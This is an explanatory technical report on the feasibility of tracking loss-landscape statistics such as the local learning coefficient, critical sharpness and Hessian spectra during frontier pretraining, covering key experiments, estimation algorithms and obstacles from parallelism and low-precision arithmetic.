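# Feasibility of routine structural monitoring in frontier pretraining

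## What structural monitoring of a pretraining run would measure

Structural monitoring is the repeated measurement, during the training of an AI model, of statistics that may reveal changes in the model's internal organisation. These statistics describe the shape of the loss surface, meaning how much the model's error would grow or shrink if its weights moved slightly in some direction. Researchers have tracked them throughout the training of small language models and found that their trends change at about the times when new mechanisms form inside the models. It is an open question whether frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, could do the same routinely, and whether they would learn anything worth acting on.

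### A pretraining run and its loss curve

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Pretraining is the long first phase of setting them. The model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. The average over text held out from training is the pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. The pretraining loss does not depend on the later phase, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve problems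 and act as an assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss trends in late 2026.

At each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compute the gradient, which gives the change in loss for a small change in each weight. An optimizer then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that should reduce the loss. The learning rate sets how far they move, and a schedule varies it over the run. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an open NVIDIA model with 120.6 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens in batches of about 25 million, or roughly a million steps. The learning rate rose over the first 200 billion tokens, stayed level for most of the run, then fell a hundredfold over the last 5 trillion. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the larger sibling model was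 saved every 25 billion tokens in a run of 20 trillion, or about 800 checkpoints.

The loss curve of a pretraining run usually has few distinctive features. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), it drops sharply at first, then declines steadily to about 1.7 by the end of 7.1 trillion tokens. Teams also monitor more than the loss. *ZGCM-1* (2026) lists training dynamics, numerical stability, hardware state and training speed, plus a fixed set of knowledge, mathematics and coding tests on saved checkpoints. The speed readings revealed a gradual decline from 585 to 554 trillion operations per second per chip after a restart, which the team then fixed. Such readings help catch faults, and the tests show what the model can do, but neither shows much about how the network does it.

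A smooth loss curve can also hide abrupt events. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a model may learn many separate abilities, each suddenly but at different times, while its overall loss still falls smoothly. They see this as a safety problem because, if an ability can appear after a little more training, tests on a checkpoint halfway through offer limited assurance about the finished model.

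### Curvature and degeneracy

The gradient gives the slope of the loss surface, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives its curvature. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with two weights and a loss of 50w₁² + w₂², the surface is a valley, steep along w₁ and gentle along w₂, and the Hessian has 100 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction, here 100. For a real model with 120.6 billion weights, the Hessian would have more than 10²² entries, too many to write out, so estimators have to measure the sharpness indirectly.

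The local learning coefficient, or LLC, describes how the area of low loss around the minimum of the same surface scales with a small tolerance ε. This area contains the points whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. In the valley it is an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, so halving the tolerance halves the area. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the LLC as the exponent λ in the relation area ∝ ε^λ (there can be a logarithmic correction, which does not matter here). For the valley, λ is 1. It would still be 1 if the coefficient in the loss were 5 or 5,000 instead of 50, because changing that coefficient changes the area but not the exponent.

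Their contrasting example is w₁²w₂⁴. The loss is exactly zero along both axes, so one can move either weight alone any distance from the origin without changing it. The exponent is ¼, and halving the tolerance removes only about 16% of the area. A surface like this is called degenerate because there are many ways to change the weights without changing the loss. At the origin, the Hessian is all zeros both for this loss and for w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, whose LLC is ½, so one cannot distinguish the two by their curvature there.

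When the loss is a simple sum of powers, each direction in which it rises quadratically adds ½ to the LLC, each quartic direction adds ¼, and each direction the model does not use adds nothing. People therefore read the LLC as a measure of complexity, since it roughly counts the directions in weight space that the data constrain.

### The unit of cost

Any measurement uses the same chips as training, so it helps to count the compute for both in one unit. The usual count comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, the chips must compute gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. A full training step therefore takes about 6 operations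 per parameter per token, or about as much compute as three forward passes over the same batch.

The count leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text, which is small only when the model is wide relative to its context. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a fraction of its parameters, the count should include only those parameters. Neither correction changes the three-to-one ratio much.

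### The founding experiment

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) reported the result that made structural monitoring look plausible. The team trained a very small language model, with two layers and 3.36 million parameters, for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. The model contained only attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The team chose this design because Olsson and colleagues had worked out in 2022 what forms inside such models. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and estimated the LLC along the run by sampling weights near each checkpoint and recording how much the loss rose.

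To divide the run into stages, they smoothed the LLC curve and computed its slope against the logarithm of training time. They marked a stage boundary at each plateau, where the slope reached zero or a local minimum below a small tolerance. This gave four boundaries and five stages.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
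| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position; predicts common short sequences |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form; predictions improve with context |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |

The entries in the last column needed separate evidence, so Hoogland and colleagues tested each one. For LM1 they compared the model's predictions with the actual frequencies of token pairs in the data. The match was closest around step 900, when the score was only 0.3 nats (the unit of loss) above the best possible. For LM2 they set the weights that encode position to zero. This barely changed the loss before step 900 but increased it afterwards. During the same stage, the model improved much more on common three- and four-token sequences than on ordinary text cut to the same length.

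LM3 and LM4 concern the induction circuit. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B when A appears again. It needs both first-layer heads that attend to the preceding token and second-layer induction heads that use this information to find the earlier match. On random artificial sequences, two first-layer heads put growing weight on the preceding token through LM3 and LM4, and two second-layer heads began finding the earlier occurrence during LM4. The loss at the 500th token of a text also fell relative to the loss at the 50th, which means the model had begun to benefit from a long context. In one sample text, the model's predictions of "Dursley", a name it handles as three tokens, improved after these stages wherever the name had already occurred.

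This is a good experiment, and the dates line up. Four more runs with different starting weights and batch orders reproduced the first four stages, although the last stage split in two in three of the five runs. But several features of the experiment matter for anyone hoping to copy it at scale.

Some boundaries are firmer than others. The LLC peaks at step 6,500 and bottoms out at step 8,500, and any reasonable rule would detect both. At steps 900 and 17,000 it only pauses while rising, so whether a rule detects a boundary there depends on the tolerance. Hoogland and colleagues say that smoothing, checkpoint spacing and the logarithmic time axis matter too. They also suspect that their reduced vocabulary of 5,000 tokens made the first plateau more prominent. They held the learning rate constant, whereas a production run changes it on a schedule, which could itself shift the statistics.

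They also dated the stages first and then searched for changes that might explain them, in a type of model whose main circuit was already known. The heads of the induction circuit begin to work together near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before the stages that the table assigns to the circuit. In a one-layer model they trained for comparison, the LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, but they did not investigate this closely. They call the evidence suggestive and claim no causal link, which seems right.

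The plateau rule rests on an analogy with Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner that weighs fit against complexity by favouring the region of weight space with the lowest nL + λ log n, where n is the number of data points, L the loss and λ the LLC. As n grows, the first term dominates, and at some point the learner jumps from a simple region with a higher loss to a more complex one with a lower loss. Stages would correspond to these jumps, and plateaus to the periods between them. However, gradient training is not Bayesian inference, and jumps of this type can only raise the LLC. The LLC's fall in LM3 has not been fully explained.

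In the same paper, Hoogland and colleagues also studied a network of about 50,000 parameters trained to do linear regression from examples in its input, and the results bear on which statistic to use. The LLC again divided training into five stages, and it fell substantially in two of them. The largest Hessian eigenvalues and the sum of all the eigenvalues revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages. The paper did not report the same comparison for the language model. If the result carried over, the curvature statistics that take less compute would miss much of what makes the LLC interesting, so the choice of statistic depends heavily on a comparison in one very small network.

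### What routine use would require

Nemotron 3 Super has about 36,000 times as many parameters as the two-layer model and trained on 5,000 times as many tokens. Researchers have since applied this kind of sampling to larger language models, of up to 100 million parameters by the time of *From Global to Local* (2025), and *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) extended it to still larger ones. Four conditions would have to hold for structural monitoring to become standard in the largest runs.

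Any estimator of these statistics has to work on weights split across thousands of chips, because a large model does not fit on one. It also has to give a stable number in mid-training. Strictly, the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in training is not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates by keeping the sampler close to the checkpoint, but they leave open why this works.

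The measurements must not take too much compute. Training the two-layer model took about 6 hours on one GPU, and measuring its LLC across the checkpoints took about 200. For the repeat runs, on a different type of chip, the team used fewer samples, and measurement took about 2 hours for 1.5 hours of training. Measurement should take a smaller share of the compute in long runs. One reading for the language model used 4,000 sampling steps, each taking about as much compute as a training step, and Hoogland and colleagues expect that larger models won't need more. If so, one reading would take about 0.4% as much compute as a million-step training run.

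The measurements must be informative, meaning that a bend in the curve corresponds to a real change inside the model, preferably one that the loss and the ordinary tests would have missed or shown later. Barez and colleagues judge the LLC evidence to be largely retrospective. Researchers find a transition and match it to a known event after training has ended, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

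The readings must also be actionable. Barez and colleagues sketch a procedure in which developers fix a quantity's acceptable range and the response to a breach in advance, measure the quantity at each checkpoint, intervene if it leaves the range, and then test the model again. They know of no published system that does all of this at scale. The plateau rule would need to change before it could be used this way, because Hoogland and colleagues applied it to a finished curve. During a live run, a plateau in the LLC can be recognised as a boundary only after the curve has started to move again, when the next stage is already under way.

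## Estimating curvature with a few forward passes

The usual algorithms for estimating sharpness repeatedly multiply the Hessian by a vector, sometimes hundreds of times, and may still fail to converge. Each multiplication also requires second derivatives, which the fast attention code in modern training systems usually cannot compute. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, therefore used critical sharpness, which requires only forward passes once the optimizer's update is known. They measured it on a model with 7 billion parameters, whereas most earlier work on sharpness used models with about 10 million.

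### Searching for the critical step

A training step with update direction Δθ and learning rate η takes the weights from θ to θ − ηΔθ. A small η lowers the loss, but a large enough η overshoots the minimum along that direction and leaves the loss higher than at the start. The critical learning rate η_c is the smallest η at which this happens, and critical sharpness is λ_c = 2/η_c.

The search starts from a guess for η_c, normally the previous reading. If the loss at that step size is below the current loss, the algorithm doubles the step size until the loss rises above the current loss. If the loss is above, the algorithm halves the step size until the loss drops below. Either way, η_c then lies between two step sizes, one twice the other. A binary search repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains η_c, until the two ends differ by less than 1/16 of the upper one. The estimate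 is the midpoint of the final interval.

In the earlier example of the valley 50w₁² + w₂², the loss at w₁ = 0.01 and w₂ = 1 is 1.005 and the gradient is (1, 2). Suppose the update direction is the gradient and the first guess is 0.05.

| Step size tried | Loss after the step | Where η_c must lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.890 | above 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.045 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| 0.075 | 0.934 | 0.075 to 0.1 |
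| 0.0875 | 0.981 | 0.0875 to 0.1 |
| 0.09375 | 1.011 | 0.0875 to 0.09375 |
| 0.090625 | 0.995 | 0.090625 to 0.09375 |

Six forward passes give η_c ≈ 0.0922 and λ_c ≈ 21.7, close to the exact value of 21.6. Kalra and colleagues also needed only 5 or 6 passes in practice, because η_c changes little from one step to the next. The first estimate can take more passes, and they cap the doubling phase at 40 tries. Six passes take about as much compute as two training steps on the same batch. They run on the same code as training, so a model split across many chips poses no new problem.

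### How it relates to the Hessian

The sharpness of that valley is 100, nearly five times its critical sharpness at this point. The second-order approximation of the loss explains the gap:

L(θ − ηΔθ) ≈ L(θ) − η Δθᵀg + ½η² ΔθᵀHΔθ

Here g is the gradient and H the Hessian. The loss returns to its starting value when the last two terms cancel, which gives λ_c ≈ ΔθᵀHΔθ / Δθᵀg. In plain gradient descent Δθ equals g. If g has components cᵢ along the Hessian's eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues are λᵢ, the expression becomes

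λ_c ≈ Σ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σ cᵢ²

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest one, and it equals it only when the gradient points entirely along the steepest direction. In the valley the gradient's components are 1 and 2, so the weights are 1 and 4, and the average is (100 + 4 × 2)/5 = 21.6.

Most large language models are trained with AdamW or a related optimizer. AdamW smooths the gradient over recent steps (momentum) and divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. The same average then applies to the preconditioned Hessian, which is the Hessian rescaled in the same way, although momentum makes the result approximate.

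### The edge of stability

Gradient descent in the valley multiplies w₁ by 1 − 100η at every step. If η is above 0.02, that factor is below −1, and w₁ swings from side to side in ever larger jumps. On any quadratic valley, gradient descent is stable only while the sharpness stays below 2/η. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when neural networks are trained on all their data at once, the sharpness tends to rise to this limit (progressive sharpening). It then hovers around 2/η (the edge of stability), while the loss keeps falling over longer periods. The weights would diverge in a quadratic valley, but the real surface is not quadratic and training stabilises itself.

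For AdamW, Kalra and colleagues derive a limit on the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian:

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and β₁ is the momentum coefficient. With η = 3×10⁻⁴, γ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, the first factor is about 6,667 and the rest is 19, so the limit is about 1.27×10⁵. Weight decay lowers it by only 1.9. The learning rate matters far more, and cutting it to a tenth raises the limit about tenfold. The derivation assumes a quadratic loss and a rescaling that barely changes between steps.

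In a language model of about 100 million parameters, the largest eigenvalue behaved roughly as this predicts. It fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed near the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the learning rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern at slightly lower values, as expected of a weighted average.

The match was worse in a small image classifier trained on its full dataset at every step. Sharpness climbed gradually, while critical sharpness stayed almost flat and then jumped to the limit. Anyone using critical sharpness to find stage boundaries would have marked one at the jump, even though sharpness had been rising all along. The averaging formula suggests that the gradient had turned towards the direction of greatest curvature. With smaller batches, both measures rose gradually from the start.

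### The reading on a 7-billion-parameter model

Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pretrained the model on 4 trillion tokens, then mid-trained it on 50 billion more from a curated mix with extra mathematics and reference text. Critical sharpness fell rapidly early in pretraining, then rose continually through the rest of pretraining and through mid-training. This rise was the first evidence of progressive sharpening in a language model of that size.

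The absolute values are less reliable than the trend. The batches were about 60 times smaller than in the original training, which changes the stability limit. The optimizer's internal averages were also unavailable, so Kalra and colleagues rebuilt them over 100 steps with the weights frozen, then averaged the readings from the next 100. A developer measuring its own run would not need to use smaller batches or rebuild the averages.

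The rise is expected given the learning-rate schedule. OLMo-2's learning rate declined throughout pretraining after a short warmup and went to zero in mid-training, so the stability limit kept rising. The curve is good evidence that the method works at 7 billion parameters, but it provides little information about the model's internal organisation.

### Relative critical sharpness

The same search can take the update direction from one loss and measure the effect on another. Relative critical sharpness is 2 divided by the smallest step size that raises loss L₁ when the update direction comes from loss L₂. If L₂ is the loss on new mathematics data and L₁ is the loss on the original web text, a high value means that even a small step towards learning the mathematics makes the model worse on the web text.

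Kalra and colleagues used relative critical sharpness to choose a data mix for further training of OLMo-2 7B. They mixed original pretraining data with mathematics in varying shares and measured the sharpness on several evaluation sets, without updating the model. When the mix was mostly mathematics, the value for web text was about ten times that for the other sets. As the share of pretraining data approached one, mathematics and the benchmarks became the more sensitive sets. The curves crossed at a share of about 0.7, where the model could take the largest steps before any of these losses rose.

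They then trained the model on a billion tokens at various shares of web text and learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, but this lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The best compromise was a share of about 0.6, close to the prediction, and a few forward passes take much less compute than a grid of training runs. However, this result covers only one model and one pair of benchmarks, and the best compromise depends on how much one values each benchmark. For OLMo-2's full mid-training mix, the method gives a share of 0.6, while the developers used 0.47, but nobody has tested whether 0.6 is better.

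Curvature should predict forgetting because, when the gradient is small, moving the weights by Δ raises the loss on earlier data by about half the squared length of Δ times the curvature along Δ. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, and they tested it by mid-training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 with an optimizer that penalises sharpness. After fine-tuning on mathematics, that model lost 31% less of its earlier ability than one mid-trained in the standard way. They caution that low curvature guarantees nothing when the weights move too far for the quadratic approximation to hold.

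### Cheaper perturbations

One can also skip the search and add random noise to the weights. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, added noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to every weight and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, averaging over ten noise samples per batch. On checkpoints of Pythia-14M, which is small enough for sharpness to be calculated exactly, the average change closely followed the true sharpness through pretraining.

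That check is reassuring but limited, since they then used the proxy on models up to about 570 times larger. For small noise, the average change is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues of the Fisher information, the matrix that relates changes in the weights to changes in the predictions, whereas sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of a different matrix. The two moved together in Pythia-14M, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that they will in a larger model.

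In *MONA*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) took an even simpler measurement while training a 6-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Usually every 1,000 steps, they moved the weights a distance of 0.001 along the gradient, recorded the rise in loss on 64 samples and put the weights back. With Muon, a popular alternative to AdamW, the rise was 0.000719 at step 500, 0.000192 at step 1,000 and 0.000083 at step 6,000, after about 100 billion tokens.

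These readings fell while OLMo-2's critical sharpness mostly rose. Timing may explain part of the difference, since OLMo-2's curve also fell at first. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, likewise found that small language models go from sharp regions to flatter ones early in training. The two measures also differ in kind. As *No Free Efficiency* (2026) explains, the rise in loss after such a move reflects both the slope and the curvature. A gradient of length 0.083 with no curvature would produce Li and colleagues' last reading, and so would a curvature of 166 with hardly any gradient. A reading could therefore fall just because the gradient shrank.

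### Why the schedule gets in the way

The most serious problem for stage detection is that curvature follows the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues saw this in Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. Their noise measure was flat during that period and surged when the rate decayed. A rule that identifies stages by bends in the curve would have picked up the learning-rate schedule instead.

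They tried to confirm the cause by resuming SmolLM3 from a late checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once with decay and once without, but the two curves looked alike and neither rose. They suspect that the different training data or the short duration explains the result, and they do not claim to have proved causation.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive test of the edge of stability in language models. They examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs of models with 43 to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, cancelled the negative curvature and simulated training at learning rates around the one the run actually used. If a slightly higher rate made the weights diverge, the run was at the edge. Many checkpoints were at the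 edge, but runs left it after a large enough cut in the learning rate, and runs with small batches stayed away from it for most of training.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, disagree about small batches. They varied both batch size and learning rate in simulations of a 150-million-parameter model, and concluded that small-batch training sits at a different edge, set by gradient noise. They argue that varying only the learning rate cannot reveal this edge. Either way, a monitoring team faces the same difficulty, because the curvature reading depends on settings that the team changes during a run.

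Batch size is one of those settings. Zhou and colleagues found that small batches led to wider basins and large batches to deeper ones. Multiplying the batch size by 16 also gave nearly the same loss curve as dividing the learning rate by 16. Many developers increase the batch size partway through pretraining, so an alarm would have to account for both the batch size and learning rate schedules before a bend could be informative.

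### What one number can miss

Even with a perfect correction for the schedule, a single curvature reading covers little of the model. Meterez and colleagues located the directions with the largest eigenvalues. With their largest batches, the most extreme directions lay entirely in one type of feed-forward matrix, possibly because some neurons there had almost stopped firing. With smaller batches, most lay in the final matrix, which produces the scores for the next token. Induction heads form in the attention layers, so they could appear without changing the largest eigenvalue. Separating the layers requires estimating the whole spectrum, which takes far more compute.

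Critical sharpness averages over more directions, but those with small gradients contribute little to it. If the valley had a third weight with a gradient of 0.1, and the curvature along it grew from 0 to 50, critical sharpness would rise only from about 21.6 to 21.7, well within the tolerance of the search. The reverse error, a false alarm, is also possible. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) notes that certain rescalings of the weights change the Hessian's statistics without affecting how well the model generalises.

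One suggestive case is OLMo-2 7B, whose accuracy on GSM8K jumped from 25% to 58% at a single checkpoint during mid-training, after 5 billion tokens. Kalra and colleagues report that critical sharpness rose continually over mid-training and mention no break at that checkpoint. A jump in a benchmark score need not mean that the model has reorganised internally, but a developer would want a monitor to flag it.

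## Estimating the Hessian spectrum when a model is split across many chips

Critical sharpness reduces the Hessian to one weighted average of its eigenvalues. The full set of eigenvalues, the spectrum, also shows how many directions are steep, how many are nearly flat and whether the loss curves downwards in any direction. The standard methods estimate the spectrum from Hessian-vector products, which most training systems are not built to compute.

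### The Hessian-vector product

An ordinary backward pass gives the gradient g. To multiply the Hessian by a fixed vector v, the software first takes the inner product gᵀv, which is a single number. It then runs a second backward pass, through all the operations of the first, to find how that number changes with each weight:

Hv = ∇(gᵀv)

In the valley 50w₁² + w₂², the gradient g is (100w₁, 2w₂), so gᵀv is 100w₁v₁ + 2w₂v₂. The derivative of gᵀv with respect to the weights is (100v₁, 2v₂), which is exactly Hv. This calculation produces one entry per weight and never forms the matrix H.

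This double backward pass takes about as much compute as two ordinary gradient evaluations. It takes more memory, because the software must keep a record of the first backward pass until the second finishes. According to *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025), it doubles activation memory (the space for each layer's intermediate results) and adds one more buffer the size of the gradient.

### From products to eigenvalues

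Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue. It starts from a random vector y of length one and repeats

y ← Hy / ‖Hy‖,  λ ≈ yᵀHy

Each multiplication stretches y most along the steepest direction. In the valley, starting at equal distances along both axes gives an estimate of 99.96 after one multiplication. Convergence is much slower when the two largest eigenvalues are close together. As *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) points out, the method also converges to the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude, so it would return a negative eigenvalue instead of the sharpness if the negative one were larger in magnitude.

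In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) cut the number of multiplications by starting from the eigenvector of the previous training step. In a four-layer model small enough for an exact calculation, that eigenvector usually turned by less than 0.1 radians per step. Five multiplications starting from it gave a smaller error than 20 starting from a random vector. They then tracked the top eigenvalue while training models with 640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters at a deliberately high learning rate. The two larger models diverged, with surges in curvature during the learning-rate warmup.

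Warm-starting from a saved eigenvector suits continuous tracking better than occasional readings. The bound on how far the eigenvector can turn grows as the weights move, so one saved thousands of steps earlier may be little better than a random guess. But computing five Hessian-vector products at every step would take several times as much compute as training, unless they used only a small part of each batch.

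Hutchinson's estimator gives the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. It draws s random vectors whose entries are +1 or −1 and averages

tr(H) ≈ (1/s) Σ vᵢᵀHvᵢ

The off-diagonal entries of H contribute zero on average, because the product of two independent signs is positive as often as negative. Monitoring the trace alone can miss changes in the spectrum, since large positive and negative eigenvalues can grow in magnitude together and leave the trace unchanged.

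Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the whole spectrum. It starts from a random vector q₁ of length one and builds a sequence of perpendicular vectors:

αⱼ = qⱼᵀHqⱼ
βⱼ₊₁qⱼ₊₁ = Hqⱼ − αⱼqⱼ − βⱼqⱼ₋₁

After m steps, the α values on the diagonal and the β values beside it form a small m × m matrix T, whose eigenvalues approximate those of the Hessian H. Each eigenvalue of T has a weight, the squared first entry of its eigenvector, which estimates the share of H's eigenvalues near it. *WinQ* (2026) gives the usual method, which runs the procedure from several vectors of random signs and combines the results.

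Two steps recover the valley's spectrum exactly. From the same diagonal start, α₁ and α₂ are both 51 and β₂ is 49, so T has 51 on the diagonal and 49 off it. Its eigenvalues are 100 and 2, each with weight one half. A real Hessian has billions of eigenvalues, and the number of steps is far smaller. Meterez and colleagues use the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. By that rule, ten steps reach 1% of the largest eigenvalue, and the 1,200 steps they ran reach below a millionth of it.

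### One product under five kinds of parallelism

Large training runs combine several ways of splitting the work. The last column of the table shows what a double backward pass adds to the normal traffic between chips.

| Parallelism | What each chip holds | What chips exchange in training | What the product adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole model and a share of the batch | Gradients, to average them | One more average, of Hv |
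| Fully sharded data | A slice of every layer and a share of the batch | Whole layers, just before use; gradients | Another gathering of every layer |
| Tensor | Part of each weight matrix | Partial results inside each layer | The same exchanges in the second pass |
| Pipeline | A few consecutive layers | Activations forwards, gradients backwards | Two more trips along the chain |
| Expert | Some of the experts in each mixture-of-experts layer | Tokens, sent to their experts and back | The same exchanges in the second pass |

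The vector v has one entry per weight, so each chip can hold the entries that match its own weights. An inner product then needs only one number from each chip, provided that weights stored on several chips are counted only once.

Data parallelism allows Hv to be computed simply, but only if the whole model, v and the record of the first backward pass fit on one chip. The Hessian of an average loss is the average of the Hessians of the individual losses, so each chip can compute Hv on its own examples, and the chips can then average the results.

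Fully sharded training breaks the double backward pass. Granziol explains that the standard code averages the gradients outside the computation graph and then clears them, so the second pass cannot trace them back to the weights. *HessFormer* avoids this by placing whole layers on different GPUs, using a feature of the Transformers library meant for running trained models. Only one GPU works at a time, so with eight GPUs, seven are idle at any moment.

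In tensor parallelism, chips exchange data in the middle of the calculation, so the software must differentiate through that exchange twice. The mathematics is simple, since the derivative of a sum across chips is a copy to every chip. But if a library defines the first derivative by hand without making it differentiable, the second pass can stop with an error or silently omit contributions from other chips.

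Pipeline parallelism splits each batch into microbatches and schedules their forward and backward passes through the chain of chips. Each chip frees a microbatch's activations as soon as it finishes the backward pass for that microbatch. A Hessian-vector product also has to retrace the backward pass from the first layers to the last, then the forward pass from the last layers to the first. Schedules designed for one forward and one backward pass don't include these two extra passes, and the chips would have to keep every microbatch's activations until the fourth pass.

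Expert parallelism needs the same extra exchanges of tokens, but the router, which picks a few experts for each token, is a bigger problem. Its choice is discrete, so it has no useful derivative. A double backward pass treats the choice as fixed and gives the curvature the model would have if no token ever changed experts.

### Code written for first derivatives

The best-known obstacle is attention. Fused attention kernels are GPU programs that process attention in small tiles and never store the full table of scores between all pairs of tokens. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) reports that none of the fast attention options in PyTorch, the most common training software, supports a second backward pass. The slow option does, but it stores the full table. It ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU when running one attention layer of GPT-2 Small on four texts of 8,192 tokens.

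Givans and colleagues wrote an exact second-derivative kernel for attention that works in tiles, and it handled 262,144 tokens on the same GPU. They also tested it in complete models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, including one mixture-of-experts model. For Llama 3.2 1B at 4,096 tokens, it cut the time for a second-order step from 653 to 247 milliseconds and peak memory from 152 to 40 gibibytes. Kalra and colleagues gave missing attention derivatives as one reason to avoid Hessian-vector products, and that reason is now weaker. But attention accounts for only part of the memory use. A full second-order step of GPT-2 Small on texts of 32,768 tokens took about 19 times as much memory as the attention kernel alone.

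Activation recomputation causes a similar conflict. To save memory, training code discards many activations during the forward pass and computes them again during the backward pass. Some implementations run a separate backward pass internally, and the software cannot differentiate through that pass to get second derivatives. Developers can switch recomputation off for the measurement, but then the activations do not fit in memory.

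Low-precision arithmetic changes what a Hessian estimate measures. Rounding weights to 8 or 16 bits turns a smooth function into a step function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Training code therefore ignores the rounding when it computes gradients, so a double backward pass gives the curvature of the function without rounding. The result also contains rounding errors from two backward passes instead of one.

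### The difference of two gradients

There is a way to avoid second derivatives altogether. One can shift the weights slightly along v, compute the gradient, shift them the same distance the other way and compute it again:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε

In the valley, the gradients at points ε to either side along v = (1, 0) differ by 200ε in their first entry, and dividing by 2ε gives a curvature of 100. The method needs only ordinary training passes, so fused attention, recomputation and pipeline schedules need no changes.

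Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, built this method for fully sharded models. Each chip shifts its own slice of the weights, and one Hessian-vector product requires the same communication as two gradient evaluations, plus at most one number per chip. On a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and eight GPUs, a product took 22 seconds, compared with 90 seconds for *HessFormer*. The rest of a Lanczos step added less than 2% to the time. Their experiments used fully sharded data parallelism, but the method should also work with other kinds of parallelism, since it only needs them to support what training already requires.

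Its weakness is the choice of ε. A large ε reaches parts of the surface where the curvature is different. A small ε makes the two gradients nearly equal, so that subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error. Granziol and Juarev give the total error as roughly

ε²T/6 + uG/ε

where u is the relative rounding error of the number format, G is the length of the gradient and T measures how quickly the curvature itself changes along v. The best ε is then proportional to the cube root of uG/T. They put it at 0.001 to 0.01 for 32-bit numbers and about 0.1 for the common 16-bit format bfloat16, whose typical error is a thousand times larger. In tests on Pythia-160M, the large eigenvalues stood out clearly when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

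This analysis covers rounding in the gradients but leaves out rounding in the weights, which gets worse as models grow. Since v has length one, its entries are typically about 1/√P in a model with P parameters, and each weight moves by only about ε/√P. With ε at 0.0001, a weight moves by about 8 × 10⁻⁹ in Pythia-160M and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ in a model with 120 billion parameters. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers around 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so most weights of that size in the larger model would round back to their original values.

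So ε has to grow with the square root of the parameter count, which increases the first term of the error. The 16-bit copies that chips normally multiply are far coarser than 32-bit values, with gaps of about 10⁻⁴ between adjacent values near 0.02. A careful measurement would therefore use 32-bit passes, which are slower than normal training and take more memory.

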